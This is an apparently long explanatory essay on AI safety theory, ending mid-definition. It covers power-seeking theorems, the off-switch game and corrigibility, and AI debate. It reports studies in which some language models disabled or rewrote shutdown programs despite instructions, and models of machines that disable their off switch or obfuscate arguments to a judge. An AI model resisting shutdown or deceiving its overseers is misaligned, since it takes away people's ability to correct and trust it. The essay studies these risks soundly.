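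By 2021 Turner had lost much of his hope that AUP could restrain very powerful systems. He thought that even if λ controlled how much impact a machine could have, competing companies would keep allowing a little more until one allowed too much. He still saw a use for AUP in robots that should not break things. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) criticises the original method for offering no principled way to choose λ and no formal guarantee on how often things go wrong. Its own method replaces the attainable values with any suitable score and adjusts λ as the system runs, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This guarantee is useful where people can tolerate and count small failures, but much less useful where a single failure could be catastrophic.

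### Why most goals favour keeping options open

In the crate gridworld, five random goals were enough to protect an outcome that was not part of any of them, and Turner did not know why. He tried to explain it by proving whatever he could about very small Markov decision processes, and his explanation became a theory of power.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

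POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

E is the average over many reward functions *R*. *V*\* is the most reward an agent can collect from state *s* with discount factor γ. The formula subtracts the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent cannot affect, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, power is 1/2 at a dead end and 2/3 in a state where the agent can choose between two places to stay forever.

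The main theorem is about agents that care only about their average reward in the long run, so all that matters to them is where they end up. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of long-run outcomes. *D* contains a copy of *D*′ if swapping the labels of some states turns every outcome in *D*′ into one in *D*. If it does, and the agent's other worthwhile outcomes share no states with these, then:

P(*D* is optimal) ≥<sub>most</sub> P(*D*′ is optimal)

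"Most" here means that if we rearrange any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions favour *D* as favour *D*′. In this sense, when one branch offers everything the other does and more, most goals favour the bigger branch.

An agent at a fork can reach one final state by going left or any of three by going right. Four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways, each representing a different goal. The highest reward is on the left in 6 of them and on the right in the other 18, so going right is optimal for three quarters of the goals. The share is the same if the rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution. Merging the three states on the right into one reduces the share to half, because the two remaining states are equally likely to have the higher reward.

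A similar result holds at any discount rate for agents that also care about earlier rewards. But as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates it, the two actions must lead into regions the agent will not otherwise reach, and one region must contain a copy of the other. Turner called this "a pretty delicate graphical requirement" in the interview, because the match has to be exact.

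Gaining power can also be suboptimal. Turner gives the example of a person who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot, and who could spend a moment upgrading their teleporter to reach that spot too. The upgrade would increase the person's power, but for almost every destination it would waste time.

### One game-over screen or thousands

Turner and colleagues illustrate the theorem with Pac-Man. A ghost is about to catch the player on the left, and the rest of the maze is open on the right. In their model, each game-over screen shows the final layout of the board. Dying now leads to one screen, while surviving leads to thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to stay alive, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

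On AXRP, Filan asked what would happen if the screen showed only "game over" however the player had died. Turner agreed that agents maximising long-run average reward would then not necessarily tend to stay alive. This is the same kind of change as merging the three final states, since the maze, the ghosts and the agent stay the same and only the final screen differs.

Turner suggested studying agents that care a lot about the future but still give some weight to what happens along the way. The argument could often work for them, and he suspected that a weaker conclusion would hold despite small mismatches between the branches. He may well be right, but that means the perfectly patient agent was a poor model of the agents people worry about.

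Whether an agent tends to seek power depends as much on what its goals are about as on the list of states. If goals can concern the agent's entire history of actions and observations, and chance plays no part, the tendency disappears, because in every situation exactly as many goals favour going left as going right. If goals concern only what the agent observes, the tendency comes back strongly. The result therefore depends on what the modeller counts as a different outcome, which the mathematics does not determine. AIXI had the same weakness, since its behaviour depended on an arbitrary choice of reference machine.

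A defender can reasonably reply that a switched-off machine can do very little, so almost any sensible description of the world gives it fewer possible futures than a running machine. The choice of states may therefore matter less in practice than it does in Pac-Man. The theorem still counts goals as if each rearrangement of rewards were equally likely, which is not how developers choose them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that it may be hard to specify a reward that does not lead to power-seeking.

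Turner said in 2021 that the paper alone should not be "a significant update for real world AI risk", because its theorem covers only perfect policies in worlds the agent can see completely. He thought the work was useful for finding out exactly where an argument that many people already believed holds and where it fails. Some colleagues were so sure of the argument that when he found cases where it failed, they suspected his model was wrong.

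### From perfect agents to trained ones

The most obvious gap in the theory is that it assumes perfect agents, which nobody trains. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the tendency to seek power depends on whether changing an agent's settings can redirect it from one outcome to another, and that the agent need not be perfect.

Suppose Pac-Man can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and his settings give these outcomes values of 10, 5 and 0, so he chooses death. If the values of death and the cherry are swapped, he goes for the cherry, and if those of death and the apple are swapped, he goes for the apple. Each setting that leads to death therefore has two swapped versions that lead to survival. If a decision-maker can be redirected in *n* such separate ways, at least *n* times as many settings lead to the larger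 set of outcomes as to the smaller one. This gives the three quarters in the fork example, where the original theorem guaranteed only at least half. The theorem does not apply to an agent that dies whatever its settings, because such an agent is not retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli then consider Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never finds its way out of the first room, so no choice of reward can make it leave. An algorithm that explores well can learn to fetch a key in one room or a sword in another, depending on which earns more. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that better training methods will be easier to redirect, which will make the agents they produce more likely to seek power. On this account, the agents of 2022 were safe only because they were not competent enough to find power-seeking plans.

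The same game shows why it is difficult to predict behaviour with the theorem. Suppose the player will die unless the first move is "down", one of five possible moves. An agent that compares the moves themselves will choose one of the other four under most settings, because they outnumber "down", and it will die. An agent that compares final outcomes will choose "down" under most settings, because surviving leads to more outcomes. To apply the theorem to a trained network, one would first have to know what the network is choosing between, which depends on its internals.

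In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to extend the theory to trained agents. They assume that an agent learns some goal that fits everything it did in training, and that all such goals are equally likely. In the game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's behavior equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

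Suppose the agent is now in an unfamiliar situation where it can accept shutdown or carry on. Its goal gives a one-time reward of 5 for shutdown and a reward of 1 for each visit to a certain room, and repeated visits are worth 3 in total after discounting. The agent accepts shutdown, because 5 is more than 3. If the two rewards are swapped, the room is worth 15 and shutdown is worth 1, so the agent carries on. It saw neither the room nor the shutdown in training, so both goals fit the training data equally well. If there are *n* states like this room, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the possible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90 per cent when there are nine such states.

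Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and ask others to test them. They assume that the agent has learned a goal, that every goal consistent with its training was equally likely to be the one it learned, that rewards are never negative, and that no state the agent can reach from the new situation appeared in training. The second assumption is probably the hardest to accept, because networks learn some patterns much more readily than others, and developers now give language models many examples of how to behave towards the people who oversee them.

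Defining the states is also a problem. If the state of a language model is all the text so far, the model never returns to an earlier state, because the text only grows. With no rooms to revisit, *n* is zero and the theorem implies nothing about shutdown. A coarser description, such as "the program is still running", restores repeated states, but somebody has to choose it and explain why the model's goals would follow it.

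### Turner changes his mind

While he was developing the theory, Turner defended it in an online exchange as a relaxed problem. He wrote that researchers would ideally start with imperfect agents that have realistic goals, but that perfect agents were a first step that could correct people's intuitions. He also pointed out that developers often use training algorithms that provably reach the optimal policy eventually. His critic replied that simplicity does not make a model useful, and that some simple models mislead the people who spend time on them. The critic said that perfect human beings would probably be born knowing a vast amount, but that this doesn't help anyone predict what actual people do.

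Turner later added a note to the exchange, agreeing that it had been misguided to think about optimal policies at all. He wrote that not listening was "a serious error and made my work way less impactful". A footnote in Turner and Tadepalli's paper already gives one reason for the change. Rewards adjust the network during training, which affects how it behaves in new situations, but the finished network doesn't necessarily try to get the reward. A theorem about the best way to maximise a reward may therefore not describe the network at all, however long the training lasts.

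He thinks the theorems may still apply to goals that a network represents internally and uses to make plans, and that the work on retargetability might apply to realistic training. Applying either one requires finding out whether a given network plans in this way.

Philosophers have been sceptical for partly similar reasons. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) raises five challenges to the leading theorems and doubts that they give much reason to expect a catastrophe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that power helps with a wide range of goals, but argues that theorems with strong assumptions about goals or environments give only limited support for that claim. It suggests that such results will predict behaviour best when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. That would make the theory least informative about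 the systems people can test safely.

### Models that resist shutdown

In 2025 and 2026, researchers looked for this behaviour directly in language models. In a typical test, a model works through a series of simple tasks on a computer and learns that the computer will shut down before the model has finished. Some models disabled or rewrote the shutdown program and kept working, in some cases after being explicitly told to let the shutdown happen. Others hardly ever did this.

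How often a model resisted shutdown depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. With the same model and tasks, changing a sentence or two could reduce resistance from most runs to very few or none. Resistance generally fell when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the work, and tended to rise when they suggested that the model would never run again.

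People who take power-seeking seriously point out that the shutdown had nothing to do with the tasks, and that the models avoided it anyway because staying on helped them finish, which is the mechanism the theory describes. They also argue that a safe system should not need a perfectly worded instruction, since people often write careless ones.

Sceptics think the model has two conflicting instructions, to finish the work and to allow an interruption, and misjudges which one matters more to its user. They argue that one added sentence of instruction should not remove a strong drive to survive. They expect clearer instructions and ordinary training to solve most of the problem.

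The sensitivity to wording fits the sceptics' account better, at least for the models that comply once the priority is clear. That account does not explain the models that resist even after a plain instruction to allow shutdown. A model that had learned to hide a dislike of being switched off might also comply in a test. Supporters of the theory could add that a model whose aims change with one sentence is what Turner and Tadepalli mean by retargetable. But their theorem would then count over all possible instructions, and users do not write instructions at random, so its result may not hold for the instructions they give.

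The theorems also deserve less credit for the warning than their dates suggest. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable agents would tend to protect themselves and gather resources, and Nick Bostrom developed the argument in the following years. Neither relied on a theorem about Markov decision processes, and researchers who tested for shutdown resistance could have got the idea from either. Turner worked out conditions under which the argument is valid, but nobody has yet shown that a language model meets them. A company deciding whether to give a model control over its own servers would learn more from repeating the shutdown test with fifty different wordings than from the theorems.

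## The off-switch game: a proof that a machine will defer, and when it fails

Turner's theorems concern machines with fixed goals, most of which give a machine some reason to stay on. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell, instead studied a machine that aims only to give a person what she wants but is unsure what that is. In 2016 they proved that it would leave its off switch alone, provided she never presses the switch by mistake.

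### Assistance games

The proof uses a framework called the assistance game, in which a human and a machine share one reward but only the human knows which outcomes earn it. Formally, the game is a Markov decision process with two players and the reward *R*(*s*, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>R</sub>; θ), where *s* is the state, *a*<sub>H</sub> and *a*<sub>R</sub> are the actions of the human and the machine, and θ is the human's goal. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act. The simplest kind of assistance game is called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

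Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward behind observed behaviour. In an interview with Filan (2021) on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described a robot that watches someone's morning routine. If the robot infers her reward and adopts it as its own, it will wash its own face and try to drink coffee. In an assistance game, it makes the coffee for her while she washes. He thought a more important difference was that a person who knows the robot is watching can act so as to teach it.

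*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves for some simple cases that even perfect behaviour can leave a person's goal ambiguous if the person isn't trying to teach it to the robot. Suppose someone who wants tea has to go to the kitchen, while someone who wants coffee could equally well go to the kitchen or to a café. If tea and coffee were equally likely beforehand, seeing the person walk to the kitchen raises the probability of tea only to 2/3. But if coffee drinkers know the robot is watching and always choose the café, the robot can conclude that anyone who walks to the kitchen wants tea.

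### Why the machine waits

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to one decision. A machine is considering an action worth *U* to a human, but does not know *U*. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the machine off.

Acting at once is worth E[*U*], the average of *U* over the machine's beliefs, so the best the machine can do without her is max(E[*U*], 0). A rational human allows the action when *U* is positive and presses the switch when *U* is negative. Waiting therefore yields whichever is larger, *U* or 0, and is worth E[max(*U*, 0)] on average. Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least *U* and at least 0, so its average is at least E[*U*] and at least 0:

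E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The machine never gains by disabling the switch. If it is unsure whether the action would be good or harmful, it does strictly better by waiting.

For example, suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.9 to an action being worth +10 and 0.1 to it being worth −5. Acting at once has an expected value of 9 − 0.5 = 8.5. Waiting has an expected value of 9, because the human blocks the action if it would do harm. The machine therefore defers, even though it is 90 per cent sure that the action is good.

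The machine defers only because the human's choice depends on *U*. If she pressed the switch at random, the machine would have no reason to protect the switch.

### When the human makes mistakes

If the human chooses wrongly 10 per cent of the time, she allows the good action with probability 0.9, which contributes 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. She also allows the harmful one with probability 0.1, which contributes 0.1 × 0.1 × (−5) = −0.05. Waiting is now worth 8.05, which is less than 8.5, so the machine acts without asking. It stops deferring once her error rate passes 1 in 19, or about 5.3 per cent. The guarantee therefore depends on the human's error rate, which the idealisation set to zero.

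A less confident machine tolerates more human error. If it gives the good outcome a probability of only 0.6, acting at once is worth 4 and waiting for the same fallible human is worth 5.2, so it waits.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Their human allows an action with probability 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*U*/β</sup>). When β is 0 she is perfectly rational, and when β is very large she might as well toss a coin. In the original example, waiting is worth about 8.6 when β is 3 and about 8.2 when β is 4, so the machine stops asking somewhere in between. If the machine's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is:

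Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| P(*C*)

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, π′ is the slope of that function, and *C* is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The term with σ² grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how closely her choices follow *U*. The other term is the machine's expected loss if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) extended the calculation to other beliefs and other kinds of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when the human is fallible, a machine with no uncertainty will disable its switch.

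It isn't always bad for a machine to ignore a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to nursery school. The car should not give the child an off switch. In the worked example, too, acting at once is better for the human on average if the machine's probabilities are right.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a machine becomes worse at choosing which action to propose when it is less certain than its evidence warrants, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. Designers would face this loss if they tried to fix the problem by making the machine less sure of everything.

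### Errors the machine does not know about

The machine in these examples knows how often the human makes mistakes. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers an error the machine doesn't know about, a wrong sign in its own description of what the human wants. An AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down is usually called "corrigible".

Carey's machine can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. One machine in ten has a plus in the formula instead of the minus, so it calculates the value as either 2 or 54. It therefore takes the risky action whatever the human tells it about θ, even if she orders it to shut down. The result is −50 in 5 per cent of all games, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No outcome is worth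 more than 2, so the other games can add at most 1.9, and the human loses on average whatever she does.

Carey then considers a machine with a hard-coded switch, which obeys a shutdown order regardless of what it calculates. The human can now order the safe action and press the switch if the machine disobeys. She gets 1 from each sound machine and 0 from each faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can find a path that avoids the place where the switch works, it takes that path, and the average becomes negative again.

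Another remedy is to give the machine as much reward for shutting down as it would expect to get by continuing. In Carey's examples, this worked when avoiding the switch slightly reduced the machine's reward. It failed when avoiding the switch slightly increased the reward, for instance because the machine could reuse the switch's parts. Carey would rather rely on one small module that engineers can verify than on all of the machine's beliefs being correct. This seems right, because people need an off switch mostly when something else has already gone wrong.

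Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues found a related weakness in a game with many rounds, in which a person repeatedly recommends one of ten actions. If the machine's list of what people might care about included irrelevant items, the machine learned to ignore them. If the list left out things that did matter, the machine could disobey in the first round and never recover. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that this happens in practice too. A company like Facebook can measure how much people use its site, but its system has no measure of how much they regret using it.

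Critics at MIRI raised a further objection, which they call the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that defers because it is uncertain has no reason to defer once it has learned everything it can. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and is unsure only about which colour that is. It could ask people about colours and still ignore them when they object to paperclips.

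Hadfield-Menell answers that nobody needs the switch if the machine really has learned what people want, and that some uncertainty will remain if people's wishes change over time. This is a good answer for a machine with a correct model of people, but Carey argues that the model may be wrong. Gleave, who has worked on assistance games, gives the example of a machine convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, the machine may conclude that she is biased against admitting her plain tastes.

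### Missing information, misheard answers and more than one round

Even a perfectly rational human may know less than the machine. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a machine that has obtained some code to delete files on a person's computer. The person knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The machine knows only whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

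| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. She refuses if she has version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees if she has version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The overall average is 1. They do better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She then knows that a question means modern code, and again agrees only if she has version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Their best joint policy therefore has the machine sometimes run code without asking her, even though she makes no mistakes and they share the same goal.

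If the machine could tell the human everything it had observed, she could safely make every decision. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving her more information, or letting her and the machine exchange a limited amount, can make the machine defer less often. A developer who cared more about a dependable switch than about the average payoff might well choose the policy worth 1, but the theory assumes that the machine maximises the payoff.

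The machine may also misunderstand the answer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example of Russell's in which an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a rational Alice first is worth 40.5. Because asking gains only 0.5, Rob will book without asking if it expects to mishear her answer more than about 1.2 per cent of the time.

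Neth also questions whether machines will value information as the proof requires. The proof assumes that the machine maximises its average payoff and expects to update its beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. Exact updating is too hard to compute in general, and an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes can reasonably refuse information that might mislead it. Neth adds that nothing in the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to maximising an average payoff. This is a more basic obstacle to applying the theorem to a language model than the size of β.

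The original game also lasts only one round, and asking takes none of the human's time or attention. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) changes both assumptions. Suppose a game has 100 rounds, with one action worth −1 and another worth +1. If the machine proposes the bad action first and the human tells it to shut down, it learns that this action is bad. But it has 99 rounds left to propose something else, so it does nothing for a moment and stays on. Giving the human a third reply, "wait", solves this, because an order to shut down then means that no other action is worth trying. When each question takes some of the human's time and attention, though, the best machine sometimes acts without asking. Freedman and Gleave point out that few people would want a household robot that asked permission before touching each cushion.

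They conclude that nobody should assume a formal proof of corrigibility will transfer to real systems. But Gleave defends the research against a stronger criticism. Any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, and as far as he knows, Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues never believed they had solved the problem under Carey's assumptions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named another limit in the original paper. In their game, the machine can learn about *U* only from the human's decision about the switch. If it could learn in another way, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of other ways to learn as a separate condition for deference, alongside a reasonably rational human and a machine with well-judged uncertainty. It also describes approaches that don't require uncertainty about the goal. Developers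 can reward deference directly in training, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed agents that are neutral about how long they run.

### What Hadfield-Menell thinks the theory is for

The Berkeley group wrote the paper partly to win an argument. Around 2015, many AI researchers thought a machine would have no reason to resist shutdown unless someone programmed it to, and the group wanted a simple model that showed otherwise. When Filan asked whether this had worked, Hadfield-Menell answered "Not really" and said this was mainly because the people he was arguing with had moved on to other subjects.

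He described assistance games as mainly an analytical tool. They let researchers state assumptions about people and machines precisely, see what goes wrong, and decide what to work on. His own priority was finding better ways for machines to estimate their uncertainty about goals. He added that the theory "doesn't directly give us a recipe". He expected benefits for ordinary products, but thought that designing a system with current technology as the solution to an assistance game would not meaningfully reduce existential risk, because methods for tracking uncertainty were not good enough for systems that could pose such a risk. He claimed less than some critics attribute to the Berkeley group, and most of the failures above are compatible with his claim.

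Hadfield-Menell's own attempt to build a cautious robot shows how much the theory leaves open. The robot's designers write down rewards for dirt paths, grass and pots of gold, and test it where there is no lava. When the robot later encounters lava, it should treat the lava's value as unknown, because the designers' rewards are no evidence about it. Hadfield-Menell had the robot infer many reward functions that the designers might have meant, and choose the route that did best under the least favourable one.

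The first version failed completely, and he took a long time to find out why. Adding the same number to every reward in a function does not change which behaviour it favours, so the inference had given each candidate function an arbitrary constant. When the planner compared the candidates, these constants often determined which one looked worst. To fix this, he had to choose an outcome that all the candidates would value equally. That choice also determined what the robot would do when it was very unsure, which the theory did not specify.

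### An assistant that builds houses

Researchers had tried assistance games mostly in tiny worlds with ten or so possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger world in a simulation of the computer game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan, with help from a machine that cannot see the plan. The plot has 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each empty or holding one of nine kinds of block, and there are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal and lose a point for each wrong one.

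Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant did not know the plan, so it got most blocks wrong at first, lost points, and learned to build almost nothing. Even with extra rewards for correct blocks, the best version built only about 7 per cent of the house.

The paper's algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from acting on it. It extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search relies on known rules and a known score, but here the assistant knows neither what the human will do next nor which blocks are correct. So besides suggesting moves and estimating how well the game will go, its network also predicts the human's next move and the right block for each cell. The search uses these predictions to simulate what might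 follow. With the same simulated human, the new assistant built 27 per cent of the house and cut the number of blocks the human had to place or break from 200 to 158.

Assuming a rational human was a problem here as well. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated humans for training an assistant. Two had learned to earn as much reward as possible, one with some random error added. These two finished about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, compared with 25 per cent for real people, and produced the worst assistants. Others, which imitated recordings of five real people, predicted individual moves well but built too slowly, apparently because small errors accumulated. The best assistants were trained with simulated humans that planned ahead while staying close to what the recorded people would have done.

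Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained in ways that resemble the early stages of training a language model. One predicted the human's next moves and made them itself when it was confident, much as code-completion tools do. Another was trained further on recordings of an expert helper.

| Assistant | Share of house built by the assistant | Blocks placed or broken by the simulated human |
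|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts the human | 2.3% | 240 |
| Imitates an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26% | 179 |

Sixteen people also built houses with the assistants and rated their helpfulness on a five-point scale. AssistanceZero averaged 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. The participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to correction. When it had built the walls too high and a participant broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

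The theory predicts this behaviour, since the assistant treats what the person does as evidence about the goal. But the game has no off switch, and a misplaced block is easy to remove. Every true goal was a grid of blocks, as the assistant assumed, so the test included no error like Carey's wrong sign or a missing item on the list of things people care about. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their assistant with one trained by full reinforcement learning from human feedback, because it is hard to judge a single move on its own. The results therefore do not show that assistance games are better than the method companies use.

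They also outline a version for language models. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over several turns, and another model would then judge whether the assistant had done the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and less reason to deceive the user, because its reward would not depend on pleasing the user. The reward would still depend on the judge and on whoever wrote the list of tasks.

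The design is the clearest success of the four kinds of transfer. Real people used an assistant built on an assistance game, though only after its makers had replaced the model of a rational human with a more realistic one. The guarantee has not transferred, because no system in use is known to meet its conditions. The paper's warning that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct is sensible, but the shutdown tests on language models are weak evidence for it because they did not measure how certain a model was of its user's goal. Researchers on both sides have adopted the vocabulary, and Carey used it to show why a machine should have an off switch that works even when the machine's calculations are wrong.

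## AI debate: from a complexity theorem to tests with people and models

The off-switch game assumes that a person can tell whether an action is good once a machine proposes it. This assumption becomes less realistic as AI systems do more work that people cannot follow, and training on people's approval has the same weakness. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system more capable than its supervisor. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge, and supported the idea with a theorem about ideal debaters. Researchers have since tested debate with people and with language models, and have revised the theory more than once because of the results.

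### How a debate works

Two AI systems, often copies of one model, each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win the debate, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer thinks it can change the judge's mind. The players follow a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle, so she doesn't have to compare all the beaches, temperatures and fares.

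The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues thought only experiments could show whether this is true in a given setting. If it is, training should teach both systems to be honest. Developers would need debates only during training, and the finished system could answer questions directly.

### One leaf of the tree

The theorem uses three classes of problem from computer science. P contains the problems that a polynomial-time method can solve, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question. Computers can usually run such methods in practice. NP contains the problems for which such a method can check a proposed solution, such as a completed sudoku. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as playing perfectly in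 a version of Go with a limited number of moves.

In the theorem, a polynomial-time program takes the place of the human judge. A judge who answers questions alone can handle problems in P, and one who checks the answers of a single AI system can handle NP. A judge who listens to a long enough debate between two perfect players can handle all of PSPACE. In symbols, the answer to a question *q* is yes if:

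∃*x*<sub>0</sub> ∀*x*<sub>1</sub> ∃*x*<sub>2</sub> … *H*(*q*, *x*<sub>0</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, …) = 1

*H* is the judge's verdict and each *x* is a statement. The formula means that Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until the judge rules for her.

Counting prime numbers shows why debate takes so little of the judge's time. There are six primes from 1 to 16. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to divide the range in half and give a count for each half. Because her total is false, at least one of these counts must be false too, and Bob picks a false one.

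| Alice's claim | How she divides it | What Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 1 to 16 | 4 from 1 to 8, 3 from 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 3 primes from 9 to 16 | 1 from 9 to 12, 2 from 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 |
| 2 primes from 13 to 16 | 1 from 13 to 14, 1 from 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 |
| 1 prime from 15 to 16 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The claims form a tree with 16 leaves, one for each number. The judge checks that Alice's sums add up and that 15 is 3 × 5, and never looks at the other 15 leaves. For a range of about a trillion numbers, halving the range 40 times would be enough to reach a single number. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have found nothing false to challenge.

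Bob can do this only if he knows how many primes each range contains. The theorem assumes that both players have as much computing power as they need, that they always play as well as possible, and that the judge's decision about the last claim counts as the truth. These are idealisations, but the theorem keeps the hard part of the real problem because the judge's abilities stay limited. Irving and colleagues described the complexity results as only analogies, and did not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

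According to Quanta Magazine, language models were too weak to debate in 2018, so the first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could see only a few pixels, which the two players chose. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. The players could choose misleading pixels but could not invent any, which made lying harder than in a debate conducted in words.

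### A flaw that nobody can find

Researchers then had people play the debaters. In 2020 Beth Barnes described a strategy that had emerged unplanned in these trials. A dishonest debater could build a long, complicated argument that both sides knew must contain a mistake, though neither could say where. This became known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem with another example about primes. Alice claims that a certain enormous number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both players can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Alice divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one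 of these claims is false, but if he guesses which, he will probably pick a true one and lose. This problem did not show up in the 2018 theorem because the theorem assumed that Bob had unlimited computing power.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras removed that assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their protocols, the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps to win, even if the dishonest side can use exponentially many. They also extended the theory to AI systems whose behaviour is partly random. In exchange, they gave up dividing the argument into smaller and smaller claims, so the debaters have to write out a complete argument that people could check. A model that proposed a large change to a program would have to document how and why every piece worked, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

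In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, Alice, the prover, again breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now gives each one a probability of being true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then chooses a subclaim and states whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues from there until the judge settles the last claim, and Alice is rewarded for Bob's errors only if she has predicted their direction.

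With ten ranges, Bob could give each of Alice's claims a probability of 90 per cent. If Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, the claim she picks is probably true, and Bob is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If she then divides that range into ten and still doesn't know where the factors are, he is wrong by about 1 point, so she gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she cannot find herself.

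But Bob can use the same tactic against an honest argument, by casting a little doubt on each of its parts. The theorem therefore needs a stability assumption. Suppose that the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, and that the errors may be related in any way. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε:

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

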